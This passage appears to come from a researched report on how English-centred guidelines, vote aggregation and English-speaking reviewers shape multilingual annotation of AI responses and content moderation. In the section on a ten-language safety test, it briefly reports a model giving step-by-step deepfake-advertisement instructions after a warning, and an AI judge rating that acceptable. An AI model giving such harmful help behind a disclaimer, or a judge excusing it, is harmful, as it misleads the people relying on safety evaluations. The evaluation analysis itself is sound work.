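English also influenced the choice of categories. The researchers looked at responses in several languages and drafted seven categories, then practised on English examples and kept the four they could apply consistently. They would probably have dropped a distinction that is obvious in Yoruba but hard to draw in English. A model working from English definitions then helped choose which lines to show the annotators, who might therefore never have seen a form of disagreement unlike anything in English.

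Such choices can affect a study's conclusions. Five of the seven models tested used the most praise in Hindi, which the researchers found counterintuitive because earlier work describes compliments as more restrained in South Asia. The models may flatter Hindi speakers more, but part of the result could come from the definition of praise, which included words such as "important" and "interesting", if their Hindi equivalents are more neutral. The researchers acknowledge that their work remained centred on English, although they encouraged annotators to reject labels that did not fit.

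### What the ten-language test found unclear

Singapore's institute wrote one annotation guide for the whole joint test. The published criteria and excerpts are in English, and Vij and colleagues do not mention translating them. They report the number of human annotators for only a few languages:

| Language | Human annotators | Judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Not stated | 18.9% |
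| Telugu | 1 | 15.0% |
| Mandarin Chinese | Not stated | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 1 | 8.9% |
| French | Not stated | 8.3% |
| Korean | 4 | 6.7% |
| Cantonese | 1 | 5% or less |
| English, Kiswahili, Malay | Not stated | 5% or less |

Disagreement arose most often over responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. The judge often treated the warning as enough. In one Telugu test, a model gave step-by-step instructions for a deepfake advertisement that used a brand's spokesperson without permission. The judge rated the response acceptable because it ended with a short discussion of ethics.

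These percentages do not show who was right. Telugu had only one annotator, so it is impossible to tell how many of the 15% were that person's mistakes. Seeing the judge's verdicts may also have made the humans agree with it more often.

People also disagreed with one another. A model gave similar answers in English and French when asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection. The English annotator thought the answer was too vague to use, while the French annotator thought it was detailed enough to help. The four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same response again. They suggested replacing the choice between acceptable and unacceptable with several grades.

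Vij and colleagues asked for clearer guidance on borderline cases, such as when a factual description of a crime becomes help in committing it. Better English guidelines could clarify these cases for every language. They would help less with the Farsi annotator's request for guidelines specific to each language, especially for recognising refusals. The institutes also added a "not applicable" label during the work because some responses, such as gibberish, fitted neither of the original labels.

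In more than 80% of cases where the English and non-English verdicts differed, the models had given genuinely different responses. Differences between annotators explained fewer than one in five, so unclear guidelines were not the main reason results differed between languages. But this comparison can't reveal a rule that misled all the annotators in the same way, because their verdicts would have matched.

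### Evidence on the language of the guidelines

No experiment found so far has given human annotators the same items and rules and changed only the language of the rules. The closest test, in *Pushback in a Haystack*, used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the annotator. The model labeled responses under two sets of English instructions, one with English examples and the other with examples in the language of the responses.

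With Yoruba examples, the model's agreement with one Yoruba annotator rose from 0.64 to 0.68, and with the other from 0.60 to 0.66. German examples made almost no difference. These results suggest that local examples can help even when the rules stay in English, particularly in a language that models handle less well. A person who speaks Yoruba may gain less from the examples than the model did, or may gain more because they show that the developer accepts Yoruba manners.

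*Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) found that more people said they would push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others when they read the dilemma in a foreign language, perhaps because the foreign language aroused less emotion. Those participants read the entire dilemma in the foreign language, whereas an annotator with English guidelines still reads a rude message in their own language, where it can keep its emotional force. The effect is therefore more relevant to projects that ask annotators to judge items in English translation.

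### English, translated or local guidelines

The strongest argument for English guidelines is that everyone works from the same text. The developer can read it, knows what each annotator was told, and can compare results across languages. A single text is also easier to revise. Developers often change their rules during calibration, and if the guidelines exist in ten languages, each change requires nine translations. Annotators with an outdated version would keep labeling by a rule the developer had dropped.

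Translating the guidelines makes them easier to read and lets a vendor hire people who don't know English, but it doesn't change what they require. Annotators following a perfect translation of the rule against filler would still mark responses down for greetings.

The Malay team proposed agreeing on a list of key nouns and verbs before translating, so that these words would have the right tone in every language. A second translator could also translate the guidelines back into English without seeing the original. If "forge" came back as "copy", the developer would know there was a translation error.

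Speakers of the language can also write the guidelines themselves, starting from the developer's aims. In the invented project, the aim might be a message that gets the fence mended without offending the neighbour. The speakers could then count greetings to an older person as part of the message, and define filler as sentences the recipient wouldn't miss.

The guideline writers might turn the manners of their own town or class into rules for everyone, so they should come from more than one group. They also need to decide which speakers the guidelines are for. In the joint test, the translator wrote the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong, but the annotator judged the responses by the laws and norms of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt about using *The Waste Land* without permission no longer tested anything, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada.

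| Guidelines | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| English only | One standard that is quick to revise | English terms and examples decide unclear cases |
| Translated | Open to people who do not read English | English assumptions remain, and translation adds errors |
| Locally written | Rules can reflect how people use the language | Harder for the developer to check and compare |

A compromise is to keep a short set of principles in English and have speakers add examples in their own language. An English explanation beside each example would let the developer see why a longer message, for instance, is the better one. If a principle changed, only its examples would need revising. English guidelines may be enough for questions of fact or arithmetic. Local examples are most useful for tone, humour, insult and refusal.

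### A pilot with two versions

A developer can test whether local guidelines help before paying for a full set. It could give annotators the English version for some response pairs and the local version for others, then compare their votes with the choices of a panel of ordinary speakers. The panel would see no guidelines and would say which message they would rather send or receive. This is a better standard than agreement among the annotators, which rises when they share a mistake.

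Suppose the annotators match the panel's majority on 70% of pairs under the English version, and the developer wants to know whether the local version raises this to 80%. The number of pairs needed for each version is:

pairs per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here *p₁* is 0.70 and *p₂* is 0.80. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size). The result is about 290 pairs per version. With one vote per pair, the two versions need 580 votes, or 145 from each of the four annotators in the invented project. Detecting a smaller rise, from 70% to 75%, would take about 1,250 pairs per version.

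Most pairs may not depend on the disputed rule. In the earlier example, a greeting decided 100 of 1,000 pairs, so local guidelines could improve agreement by at most 10 points. A pilot should therefore include many requests, apologies and refusals, where the two versions of the guidelines are likely to lead to different votes. The result would then apply only to those kinds of message.

The formula also treats the votes as independent. If two annotators used the English version and the other two used the local one, any difference might come from the annotators rather than the guidelines. With only four annotators, each should use both versions on different pairs, and half of them should start with the English one. Someone who has read the local examples may still remember them while applying the English rules. A vendor that can recruit a few dozen people for the pilot should assign each person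 one version at random.

Everyone in these two groups should be able to read English, even those who receive the local version. Otherwise the developer would be changing the annotators and the guidelines at the same time. A third group of people who do not read English and work from the local version could then show how much hiring only English readers affects the votes.

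## Counting a few votes and measuring agreement

The vendor has to turn the few votes on each pair into one label. The simplest way is to take the majority. How much this improves the labels depends on how often each annotator is right and whether the annotators tend to be wrong about the same pairs.

### What extra votes add

Say that an annotator is right when they choose the response that most speakers of the language would prefer, and that each of three annotators is right 75% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are. If they make their mistakes independently, the chances are:

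all three right = 0.75³ = 0.422

exactly two right = 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.422

Together these come to 84.4%. The same sum for five votes gives 89.6%. The second and third votes add 9.4 points, and the fourth and fifth add only 5.3. In the invented project, going from three votes to five would require 2,000 more votes and correct about 53 of the 1,000 labels.

Annotators rarely make their mistakes independently. Suppose the three annotators always vote the same way on 30% of the pairs because the same things convince or mislead them all. On those pairs, the majority is only as accurate as a single annotator, who is right 75% of the time. On the rest, where their votes are independent, the majority is right 84.4% of the time. Its overall accuracy is therefore 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 84.4%, or 81.6%.

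The loss is less than three points, but unanimous votes become much less trustworthy. With independent mistakes, the three annotators all agree on 44% of pairs, and 96% of those unanimous labels are right. With the shared votes, they all agree on 61% of pairs, but only 86% of the unanimous labels are right. In 1,000 pairs, the number of unanimous mistakes rises from 16 to 86. The invented project accepts every unanimous vote without review, so nobody would check those 86 labels.

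Some pairs can also mislead most annotators. Annotators might be right 90% of the time on 70% of the pairs, but only 40% of the time on the rest, where an English rule favors the wrong response. Their average accuracy would still be 75%.

| Votes per item | Independent mistakes | Annotators vote as one on 30% of pairs | 30% of pairs mislead most annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
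| 3 | 84.4% | 81.6% | 78.6% |
| 5 | 89.6% | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| 7 | 92.9% | 87.6% | 78.5% |
| Very many | 100% | 92.5% | 70.0% |

In the last column, more votes eventually make the labels worse, because a large group of annotators gets the misleading pairs wrong more reliably than a small group does.

### Why a small pool makes the same mistakes

Annotators who share a dialect, a background and a set of guidelines tend to make the same mistakes. Annotators in a pool of four have probably also attended the same training session, and they can easily ask one another about a difficult pair.

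Guidelines can produce agreement even when annotators have no real preference. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the NVIDIA dataset with 13 widely used languages, Wang and colleagues told annotators to slightly prefer the shorter response when two seemed tied. Annotators who can't decide will then choose the same response. In a language where politeness takes a few extra sentences, this rule would favor the less polite response in those pairs.

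The guidelines also require annotators to assume that the user is fluent in English when they score a response in the wrong language. An English answer to a Chinese prompt therefore loses two points for clarity, while a Japanese answer loses four. Annotators who apply this rule will agree that the English answer is the less serious failure, even though a user who reads neither English nor Japanese couldn't use either answer.

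The order of the responses can also bias all the annotators in the same way. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier English dataset in which annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may favour whatever they read last. If order is the cause, a vendor can show half of the annotators the responses in reverse. This doesn't remove the bias, but it stops it from pushing all the votes on a pair in the same direction.

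### What kappa and alpha measure

Two annotators who agree on 80% of pairs may not be doing very well, because two people who toss coins would agree on 50%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both annotators choose response A half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.60. A kappa of 0 means the annotators agree no more often than they would by chance.

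Krippendorff's alpha works in much the same way but is calculated from disagreement. It compares how much the annotators disagree about the same item with how much they would disagree if someone shuffled all the votes among the items. Projects often use it when there are more than two annotators or when some of them skipped items.

Both scores can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the votes are the same. Two annotators who each mark 90% of responses as harmless would agree on 82% by chance, so if they agree on 80%, their kappa is −0.11. For this reason, Bhalerao and colleagues used Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently and would be about 0.76 for these votes. Their annotators scored 0.67 in Romanian, 0.37 in Chinese, 0.28 in English and 0.26 in Hindi. Since English scored nearly as low as Hindi, a low score in a small language does not by itself show that its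 annotators are worse.

A high score does not show that the annotators are right, either. Two annotators who always pick the shorter response without reading the text will agree on 100% of the pairs. If the software shows the shorter response as A half of the time, each annotator chooses A on half of the pairs, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 1. The correction for chance removes only the agreement expected from how often each annotator chooses A or B, so a shared habit or a shared misunderstanding of the guidelines still counts as real agreement.

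### How uncertain a score is

Agreement scores often come from a small sample of items, and a different sample would have given a different score. The margin of error for raw agreement, at the usual 95% level, is:

margin = 1.96 × √( agreement × (1 − agreement) / number of items )

For 80% agreement on 50 items, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. With 300 items, the margin shrinks to 4.5 points. Kappa is even less certain. If chance agreement is 50%, the margin doubles, so a kappa of 0.60 from 50 items could plausibly be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.82.

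If a vendor rejects a batch because its kappa fell from 0.65 to 0.55, the drop may be due only to the choice of items. The margin of error also doesn't account for which annotators the vendor happened to hire, and adding more items doesn't reduce that source of variation.

### Agreement after filtering in HelpSteer3-Preference

Scale AI ran the three English-language parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, and another vendor, Translated, ran the multilingual part. Three to five annotators judged each sample on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so annotators had to prefer one response at least slightly, unless they marked both as invalid. The English justifications, which had to be 10 to 50 words long, averaged 144 characters in the multilingual part and 228 in the general part, perhaps because many of the multilingual annotators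 were writing in a second language.

Wang and colleagues then processed the votes in several steps:

1. They removed any sample that at least one annotator had called invalid.
2. They kept the three votes closest to one another and discarded the rest.
3. They removed the sample if those three votes still differed by more than two points.
4. They averaged the three votes and rounded the result to a whole number.

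After this, weighted kappa was 0.857 for the multilingual part, compared with 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.896 for general prompts and 0.897 for code. Weighted kappa penalises large differences between votes much more than small ones, so a vote of −1 against a vote of +1 lowers it only slightly, even though the two annotators disagree about which response is better.

These scores cover only the votes that the procedure keeps. If five annotators vote −2, −1, +1, +1 and +2, it keeps the three positive votes. The finished sample then appears to have three annotators in full agreement, although two of the five preferred the other response.

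Wang and colleagues measured agreement on the earlier English dataset before and after nearly the same filtering, which gives an idea of how much this matters. The raw votes had a weighted kappa of 0.489, which rose to 0.843 after they kept the three closest votes and removed widely split samples. Leaving out samples with an average of zero raised it to 0.878. They describe removing outliers as an effective way to improve agreement. It does make the remaining labels more consistent, but the annotators themselves agreed no more than before.

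Random votes would also score well after this filter. If three annotators each chose one of the six options at random, the filter would keep 60 of the 216 possible outcomes, and in 54 of those all three votes would favour the same response. Filtering would raise weighted kappa from zero to about 0.83, or to 0.76 if the calculation treats the six options as evenly spaced. NVIDIA's annotators did better than chance, as their raw score of 0.489 shows, but after filtering their score is hardly distinguishable from that of random votes.

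With five votes, the two-point limit never removes a sample, because at least three annotators must favour the same response and votes on the same side of the scale cannot differ by more than two points. Paying for extra annotators therefore makes it easier for a disputed sample to pass.

Wang and colleagues report only the score after filtering for the multilingual part. A buyer given such a figure should also ask for the raw score and the share of samples the vendor removed.

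### Why the multilingual preferences cluster near zero

The multilingual preferences had a single peak near zero, whereas in the other three parts most samples had a clear winner. Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations. Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give strong judgements, while Translated's annotators hedged more often. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the models' answers might have differed less. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations users had with ChatGPT before April 2023.

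Neither explanation fits all the data. Scale AI also annotated the earlier English dataset, whose preferences peaked at zero too. The code prompts came from ShareGPT as well, yet the code preferences have two clear peaks. Both causes could still have contributed, or Scale AI could have changed its training between the projects.

Annotators could not vote zero, so a sample gets that label only when the three remaining annotators split over which response was slightly better. Part of the multilingual peak is therefore made up of pairs on which annotators mildly disagreed. Wang and colleagues published these samples but did not use them to train their reward models.

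The clustering may also explain the lower multilingual kappa. Kappa measures disagreement relative to how widely the preferences are spread, so the same amount of disagreement gives a lower score when most preferences are close to zero. As a rough check, multiplying (1 − kappa) by the square of the published standard deviation gives 0.41 for the multilingual part, 0.43 for general prompts, 0.45 for science and mathematics, and 0.38 for code. By this measure, the multilingual annotators disagreed about as much as the others.

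The score also combines all 13 languages. Chinese makes up 30% of the multilingual samples and Indonesian only 2%, or about 170 samples. If Indonesian annotators had agreed half as well as the rest, the combined score would have fallen by only about 0.01.

### Two annotators per language in African translation

In *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked with languages much closer to the invented project's. They collected scores from 0 to 100, rather than preference labels, for how well machine translations into 13 African languages kept the meaning of the original. For each language, two bilingual native speakers with university degrees both scored the same 300 translations so that the researchers could compare their scores.

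The two correlations below would be 1 if the annotators' scores matched perfectly. Rank correlation depends only on how each annotator ordered the translations.

| Language | Correlation | Rank correlation | Items kept for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 0.76 | 0.77 | 4,820 |
| Kikuyu | 0.74 | 0.78 | 4,752 |
| Hausa | 0.41 | 0.48 | 4,693 |
| Lingala | 0.40 | 0.34 | 4,626 |
| Igbo | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1,501 |
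| Zulu | 0.25 | 0.11 | 1,905 |

Because agreement was weak in Igbo and Zulu, Li and colleagues filtered these annotations further and used the remaining ones only for training. They had collected 6,300 distinct items in each language, so about a quarter of the Igbo items and less than a third of the Zulu items were left.

The weak agreement scores are surprising because the researchers chose their annotators partly for agreeing with each other. Candidates took a test of 22 items, and the two hired had to give similar scores on more than 80% of them. With so few items, the margin of error is about 17 points, so a pair could easily pass by luck.

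The Zulu data may have the same problem as the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference. Li and colleagues report that translations into Zulu generally scored high, while those into Kikuyu scored much lower. If most translations are good, annotators have to rank small differences, and they will agree less than when some translations are plainly bad. The Zulu annotators may have been just as careful as the Kikuyu ones.

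### Judging the English and the translation together

*PolyGuard* collected three votes each on only 50 items per language. Annotators saw an English text with its translation and marked each as harmful or safe.

Agreement among annotators was modest, with alpha ranging from 0.34 to 0.48 for the English texts and from 0.33 to 0.48 for the translations. The published average is 0.46, but the scores for the individual languages average about 0.41. However, the majority label for the English text nearly always matched the majority label for its translation, with an average alpha of 0.94. The researchers concluded that the translated texts had kept their original meaning.

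That may be true, but the same three people judged both texts. Someone who has just marked the English version as harmful is likely to mark the translation the same way, even if it sounds milder or makes little sense. In French, the judgments of the two versions matched perfectly, although the annotators agreed with one another only moderately, at 0.48 for the English texts and 0.47 for the translations.

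A stricter test would give the English text to one group and the translation to another, so that the second group couldn't use the English to recover a meaning the translation had changed. When preference projects show annotators an English translation beside each response, the annotators may likewise rely on the English to interpret the response.

### Ways of combining the votes

The choice of method matters most when annotators disagree. In the example of the neighbour's goats, suppose the two annotators who preferred the polite message (response B) thought it was only slightly better. The third, applying the rule against filler, thought the blunt message (response A) was much better. On NVIDIA's scale, their votes are +1, +1 and −3.

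| Method | Result for this pair |
|---|---|
| Majority | B |
| Average | −0.33, slightly in favour of A |
| NVIDIA's filter | The pair is removed |
| Weighting by annotator | A only if the third annotator counts for enough |
| Keeping every vote | Two votes for B and one for A, with their strengths |
| Adding a model's vote | B wins 3–1, or the vote is tied 2–2 |

A majority vote doesn't count how strongly people feel, which is an advantage when some annotators habitually use the ends of the scale and others avoid them. An average uses more of the information but lets one emphatic person outweigh two cautious ones. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling each annotator's scores using that person's own average and spread. Preference votes could be rescaled in a similar way if each annotator has judged enough pairs to show what is normal for them.

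Weighting votes can help a lot when annotators differ in skill. If one annotator is right 90% of the time and the other two 65%, a simple majority is right 83% of the time, which is worse than using the best annotator alone. For independent annotators with a known accuracy *p*, the best weight is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). This gives the best annotator a weight of 2.2 and the others 0.6 each, so the other two can never outvote the best one.

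The vendor has to estimate these accuracies. It can use test items whose answers it trusts, but if an English-speaking team wrote those answers, annotators who share that team's interpretation will receive the highest weights. Statistical methods can also infer accuracy from the votes alone, by giving more weight to people who usually agree with the others. Like a rule that excludes outlying annotators, such a method could penalize the only villager in a pool of graduates as if they were careless.

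A model's vote costs almost nothing, so it is tempting where annotators are scarce. Take two human annotators who are each right 75% of the time, with a model as the third voter. The humans agree on 62.5% of pairs and the model decides the other 37.5%. If its mistakes are independent of theirs, the label's accuracy is:

accuracy = 56.25% + 37.5% × (model's accuracy on the pairs that split the humans)

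If the model is right on half of the disputed pairs, total accuracy is 75%, no better than one annotator's. If it is right on 75% of them, it is as useful as a third person. Its accuracy on easy pairs doesn't matter because the annotators already agree on those. A model that leans towards an English reading would cause errors on the disputed pairs, and a second copy of the same model would repeat them.

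Published comparisons show how well models match human scores overall, but developers need to know more than that. In Li and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rank correlation with the human scores was 0.78 in Luo but only 0.47 in Hausa. The two Hausa annotators' correlation with each other was only 0.48, so the lower figure may reflect inconsistent human scores as much as a weak model. Bhalerao and colleagues found that the best of their nine model judges had agreement of 0.55 to 0.72 with human ratings on measures such as useful guidance, while the humans' agreement with one another was only 0.35 to 0.39. A model can come close to the typical rating even if it can't identify who is right when people disagree.

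Researchers can also discard translations whose human and automatic scores disagree sharply. Li and colleagues removed translations that annotators had placed in the top fifth but that ranked in the bottom fifth on ChrF, and vice versa. ChrF counts the short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference version. This filter catches careless scoring, but it can also remove a good translation that uses different words from the reference.

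Keeping every vote lets the project choose a method for combining them later. The vendor can deliver a majority label and also store the individual votes, with an anonymous number for each annotator. Three votes on a single pair are weak evidence of how speakers divide on it. Even if a quarter of all speakers preferred the blunt message, three randomly chosen annotators would all choose the polite one 42% of the time. But the 100 pairs in the invented project that depend on a greeting have 300 votes, enough to show whether one annotator consistently votes differently from the others.

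## Sending disputed items to English-speaking reviewers

A formula for combining votes uses only the annotators' choices. A vendor can instead send a disputed pair to an English-speaking reviewer. In the invented project, the reviewer's choice then replaces all three annotators' votes.

### What triggers an escalation

The strictest rule sends reviewers every pair on which the annotators disagree. Looser rules send only ties or narrow majorities. An annotator may also be able to flag a pair as unclear, regardless of how the others vote.

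The escalation rule determines how much of the dataset the reviewer decides. Suppose again that each annotator is right 75% of the time and makes mistakes independently. Three annotators then all agree on 44% of pairs, so if any disagreement triggers escalation, the other 56% go to the reviewer. With two annotators per pair, 37.5% go to the reviewer (2 × 0.75 × 0.25).

| Votes per pair | What goes to the reviewer | Share of all pairs | How often the majority is right on these |
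|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Any dissent | 37.5% | No majority |
| 3 | Any dissent | 56.3% | 75.0% |
| 5 | Any dissent | 76.2% | 86.5% |
| 5 | Only 3–2 splits | 35.2% | 75.0% |

Under the strictest rule, buying more votes per pair increases the share of labels that the reviewer decides. With five votes per pair, a reviewer who can't read the language would decide three quarters of the labels.

Escalating only the items that annotators disagree on also misses any mistake they all share. Flags could catch some of these mistakes, but annotators need time to raise them and some assurance that they won't be penalized for it. Gebrekidan (2024), in *Content moderation*, gathered accounts from former colleagues who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi. One said that they had 50 seconds for each item and could not talk to co-workers while working. Moderators whose accuracy fell below 90% lost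 a quarterly bonus of $100. An annotator working under similar rules would have little reason to stop and question a pair.

### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer may receive a machine translation, a gloss (an annotator's short explanation in English), the annotators' written reasons, or some combination of these.

An accurate translation can still mislead a reviewer. In the dispute about the neighbour's goats, "I hope your children are well" may be an exact translation of a sentence in response B, but the reviewer also needs to know how the message would sound without that sentence, and no translation of it can convey that. Reviewers may be less likely to ask about this when the translation is fluent than when it is garbled, because a fluent translation gives no hint that anything is missing.

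Translation can also hide bad writing. A response that copies English grammar may sound clumsy to speakers of the language, but software can easily turn it into good English, while a natural idiom may become a strange phrase. The reviewer could then prefer the response that speakers find worse. No study found so far measures how often this happens in preference labelling.

A gloss can supply the missing information, but the person who writes it has usually already voted on the item, and their wording can influence the reviewer. For example, "polite greetings" and "opening pleasantries" could describe the same sentences but lead the reviewer to different decisions. A gloss is safer if it shows where the meaning is uncertain. In its summary of a case about a Burmese post, the Oversight Board writes "Muslims (or Muslim men)", which shows the reader both possible readings.

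The reviewer then compares English text with an English rule. Response A fits the rule as written. The reviewer will choose response B only after reading and accepting an explanation of the greetings.

### When a reviewer does better than the majority

Escalation changes only the disputed pairs, so the reviewer has to be right on those more often than the majority would have been. Let *p* be the chance that an annotator is right and *q* the chance that they are wrong, so that p + q = 1. For three independent votes:

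two right and one wrong = 3p²q

one right and two wrong = 3pq²

all splits = 3p²q + 3pq² = 3pq × (p + q) = 3pq

majority right on a split = 3p²q / 3pq = p

The majority is therefore right on disputed pairs exactly as often as a single annotator is right on all pairs. If annotators are right 75% of the time, a reviewer must be right on more than 75% of the disputed pairs to improve the labels, regardless of the reviewer's accuracy on all pairs.

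If *r* is the reviewer's accuracy on disputed pairs, the accuracy of the whole dataset is:

accuracy = 42.2% + 56.25% × r

A reviewer who is right 60% of the time lowers accuracy from the majority vote's 84.4% to 75.9%. The developer then pays for three votes and a review but gets labels hardly better than one annotator's. A reviewer who is right 85% of the time raises accuracy to 90%.

Even that reviewer can lower accuracy if sent the wrong items. With five votes, the majority alone is right on 89.6% of pairs. Sending every pair with a dissenting vote to the reviewer lowers this to 88.5%, because a 4–1 majority is right 96% of the time, more often than the reviewer. Sending only the 3–2 splits raises it to 93.2%. A vendor that buys extra votes should therefore escalate only the close splits.

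### Errors that lean towards English

So far, the reviewer's mistakes could fall anywhere. Suppose instead that 40% of the disputed pairs turn on a meaning that English loses, such as whether a message without greetings sounds rude. The reviewer is right on only 20% of these, but on 85% of the rest. In 1,000 pairs, the mistakes are:

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed, meaning lost in English | 225 | 180 |
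| Disputed, other reasons | 337.5 | 50.6 |
| Unanimous | 437.5 | 15.6 |

About 180 of the reviewer's labels are wrong because of the lost meaning, and 66 are wrong for other reasons. A majority vote would have been wrong on about 56 of the 225 pairs, so the reviewer more than triples the errors on those pairs. Overall, the reviewer is right on 59% of the disputed pairs. An unbiased reviewer with the same accuracy would make as many mistakes, but they would not consistently favour blunt messages.

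In the previous section's example, an English rule misled most annotators on 30% of the pairs, and those pairs would make up 53% of the disputed ones. These percentages are invented, but pairs with a misleading English rule are probably more common among disputed pairs than among all pairs.

In that dataset, the majority would be right on only 63% of the disputed pairs, so a reviewer could be less accurate and still improve on the majority vote. But a reviewer who applies the same English rule is likely to be wrong on the same pairs as the majority.

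The bias can spread if the vendor scores annotators against the final labels. In the example, an annotator who judged all 1,000 pairs as most speakers would disagrees with 246 final labels and scores about 75%. If the vendor required 90%, as Sama did for its moderation bonus, this annotator would have to learn to vote like the reviewer. Disputes would become rarer, and agreement scores would rise.

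### Mandarin posts reviewed through Google Translate

Lien and Vishwanath provide the most direct evidence that translation changes a judgement. According to the leaked 2022 Facebook document they studied, the company used Google Translate because it lacked moderators for some languages.

Lien and Vishwanath took four Mandarin posts from the document with Facebook's translations. One of the researchers, a native speaker, wrote down what each post really meant.

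| Post | Translation from the document | Researcher's reading | Which readers objected more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 猴里屎也 | "Monkey" | "You go die" | Mandarin |
| 賊婆 | "thief" | "Devious woman" | Mandarin |
| 陣頭、衣服脫掉就是流氓! | "When you don't have clothes, you're basically a thug" | "Zhentou, they are hooligans when taking clothes off!" | Mandarin, but the difference could be chance |
| 死忠粉絲阿 | "Die loyal fans" | "Dead Chung's fans" | English |

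People in the United States read the translations, and native speakers in Taiwan read the originals. Both groups said whether each post broke rules against hate speech, violent content, nudity or sexual solicitation. The survey also included five harmless posts, such as "Happy Birthday, son!", and the researchers excluded anyone who objected to two or more of them. This left 175 of 274 respondents in the United States and 88 of 100 in Taiwan.

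Across the four posts, people who read the posts in English objected less often (z = −4.42). If the two groups judged alike, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand surveys.

The translations show how this could happen. One turned a threat into the name of an animal. Another left out the zhentou, troupes that perform at temple festivals in Taiwan, so an insult to them became a remark about anyone without clothes.

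Unlike the earlier posts, the last one drew more objections from the English readers. *死忠粉絲* is the usual Taiwanese expression for die-hard fans, but the word-for-word translation makes it sound like a wish for their death. This may explain the extra objections, and it also raises some doubt about the researcher's own reading. A bad translation can make reviewers more lenient or stricter, depending on what the English suggests.

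Four posts are too few to show how often translation changes a decision. The combined test also treats one person's four answers as if they came from four people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The two groups lived in different countries and may have different ideas of what is offensive. The check also excluded 36% of the American respondents but only 12% of the Taiwanese respondents.

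Lien and Vishwanath did not show their own English versions to anyone, so we can't tell from the survey whether a better translation would have closed the gap. Mandarin is also a high-resource language. Translation software has improved since 2022, and a current model might recognise the threat in the first post, but reviewers should expect worse translations from languages with little text.

Better translation may not be enough. *From Detection to Counterspeech* (Chala, 2026) tested moderation software on 838 posts in Amharic and Afan Oromo, two of Ethiopia's main languages. Two coders had marked 597 of them as hate speech. Given human translations of the posts, Perspective API, Google's software for detecting toxic text, found only about a tenth of the hate speech. A person reading the same translations might recognise more, and could ask questions, but the result suggests that even a human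 translation can leave out much of what makes a post hateful to readers of the original.

### A Burmese word with two meanings

Reviewers who read the language can make the same kind of mistake if their rules are based on English. In the Oversight Board's 2021 *Myanmar bot* decision, the disputed post discussed how to cut off money to Myanmar's military after that year's coup. The post used a swear word with *ta-yote*, which in Burmese can mean either China or Chinese people. Facebook's rules prohibited insulting people for their nationality but allowed insults against countries.

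Four reviewers decided that the post, or a copy of it, was hate speech. About half a million people had seen it, and none had reported it. The Board asked two translators, one in Myanmar and one abroad, and both were sure that *ta-yote* meant the Chinese state here. The Board ordered Facebook to restore the post.

All four reviewers belonged to Facebook's Burmese team, so the case isn't an example of English-speaking reviewers overruling native speakers. In another Oversight Board case, both moderators who judged an Amharic post also belonged to a team for that language, so some Facebook appeals stayed with people who could read the post.

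The reviewers were following a default that Facebook had not published. Facebook told the Board that it took the English phrase "fucking Chinese" to refer to both the people and the country unless the user gave context showing they meant only the country. English speakers can avoid the problem by swearing at "China", but Burmese has one word for both, so the same default will flag more criticism of the Chinese government when it is written in Burmese.

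Escalating items only when reviewers disagree would not have caught this mistake, because the user's appeal went to another member of the same team, who upheld the removal. Facebook also used the removed post as an example of hate speech when training its detection software. The Oversight Board recommended that Facebook give moderators its internal rules in the language they review posts in. But translating this default into Burmese would have helped only if someone had then noticed that Burmese doesn't make the distinction.

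### Who answers moderators' questions

When the former Kiswahili moderators whom Elswah interviewed took difficult cases to a quality analyst, the analyst told them to decide for themselves. Researchers led by Nuredin Ali at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) interviewed 15 more former moderators for a study of posts about the 2020–2022 war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray*, reports that the outsourcing company used majority votes to reach a consensus, but that the platform's representatives usually had the final say.

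Moderators told the researchers that managers often ignored their objections. allAfrica's *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War* quotes one quality analyst as saying of difficult decisions that "it's what policy says" that counts. Neither account states whether the platform's representatives could read the posts.

The testimony therefore confirms that people outside the language team can overrule it, but doesn't show whether they work from English text when they do. Reviewers' use of English text is confirmed by the Facebook document, which describes a shortage of moderators rather than disputes among them. Combining these two practices for preference labels is an inference.

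### The case for central reviewers

A developer may still have good reasons to let one central reviewer decide, since that person probably knows why each rule exists. A reviewer who remembers that the rule against filler was meant for chatty openings such as "Great question!" could decide that it does not apply to greetings, but would first have to know that the greetings matter to the neighbour.

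Reviewers who know the guidelines may also judge an item differently from people who know its language. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Arabic speakers applied Facebook's standards to posts that Facebook had deleted, many of them about Palestine. Most annotators did not think the posts broke the standards. They mostly agreed that hate speech did, but disagreed with one another on other topics. Facebook's software may have made some of the deletions, so the result isn't a direct test of central reviewers.

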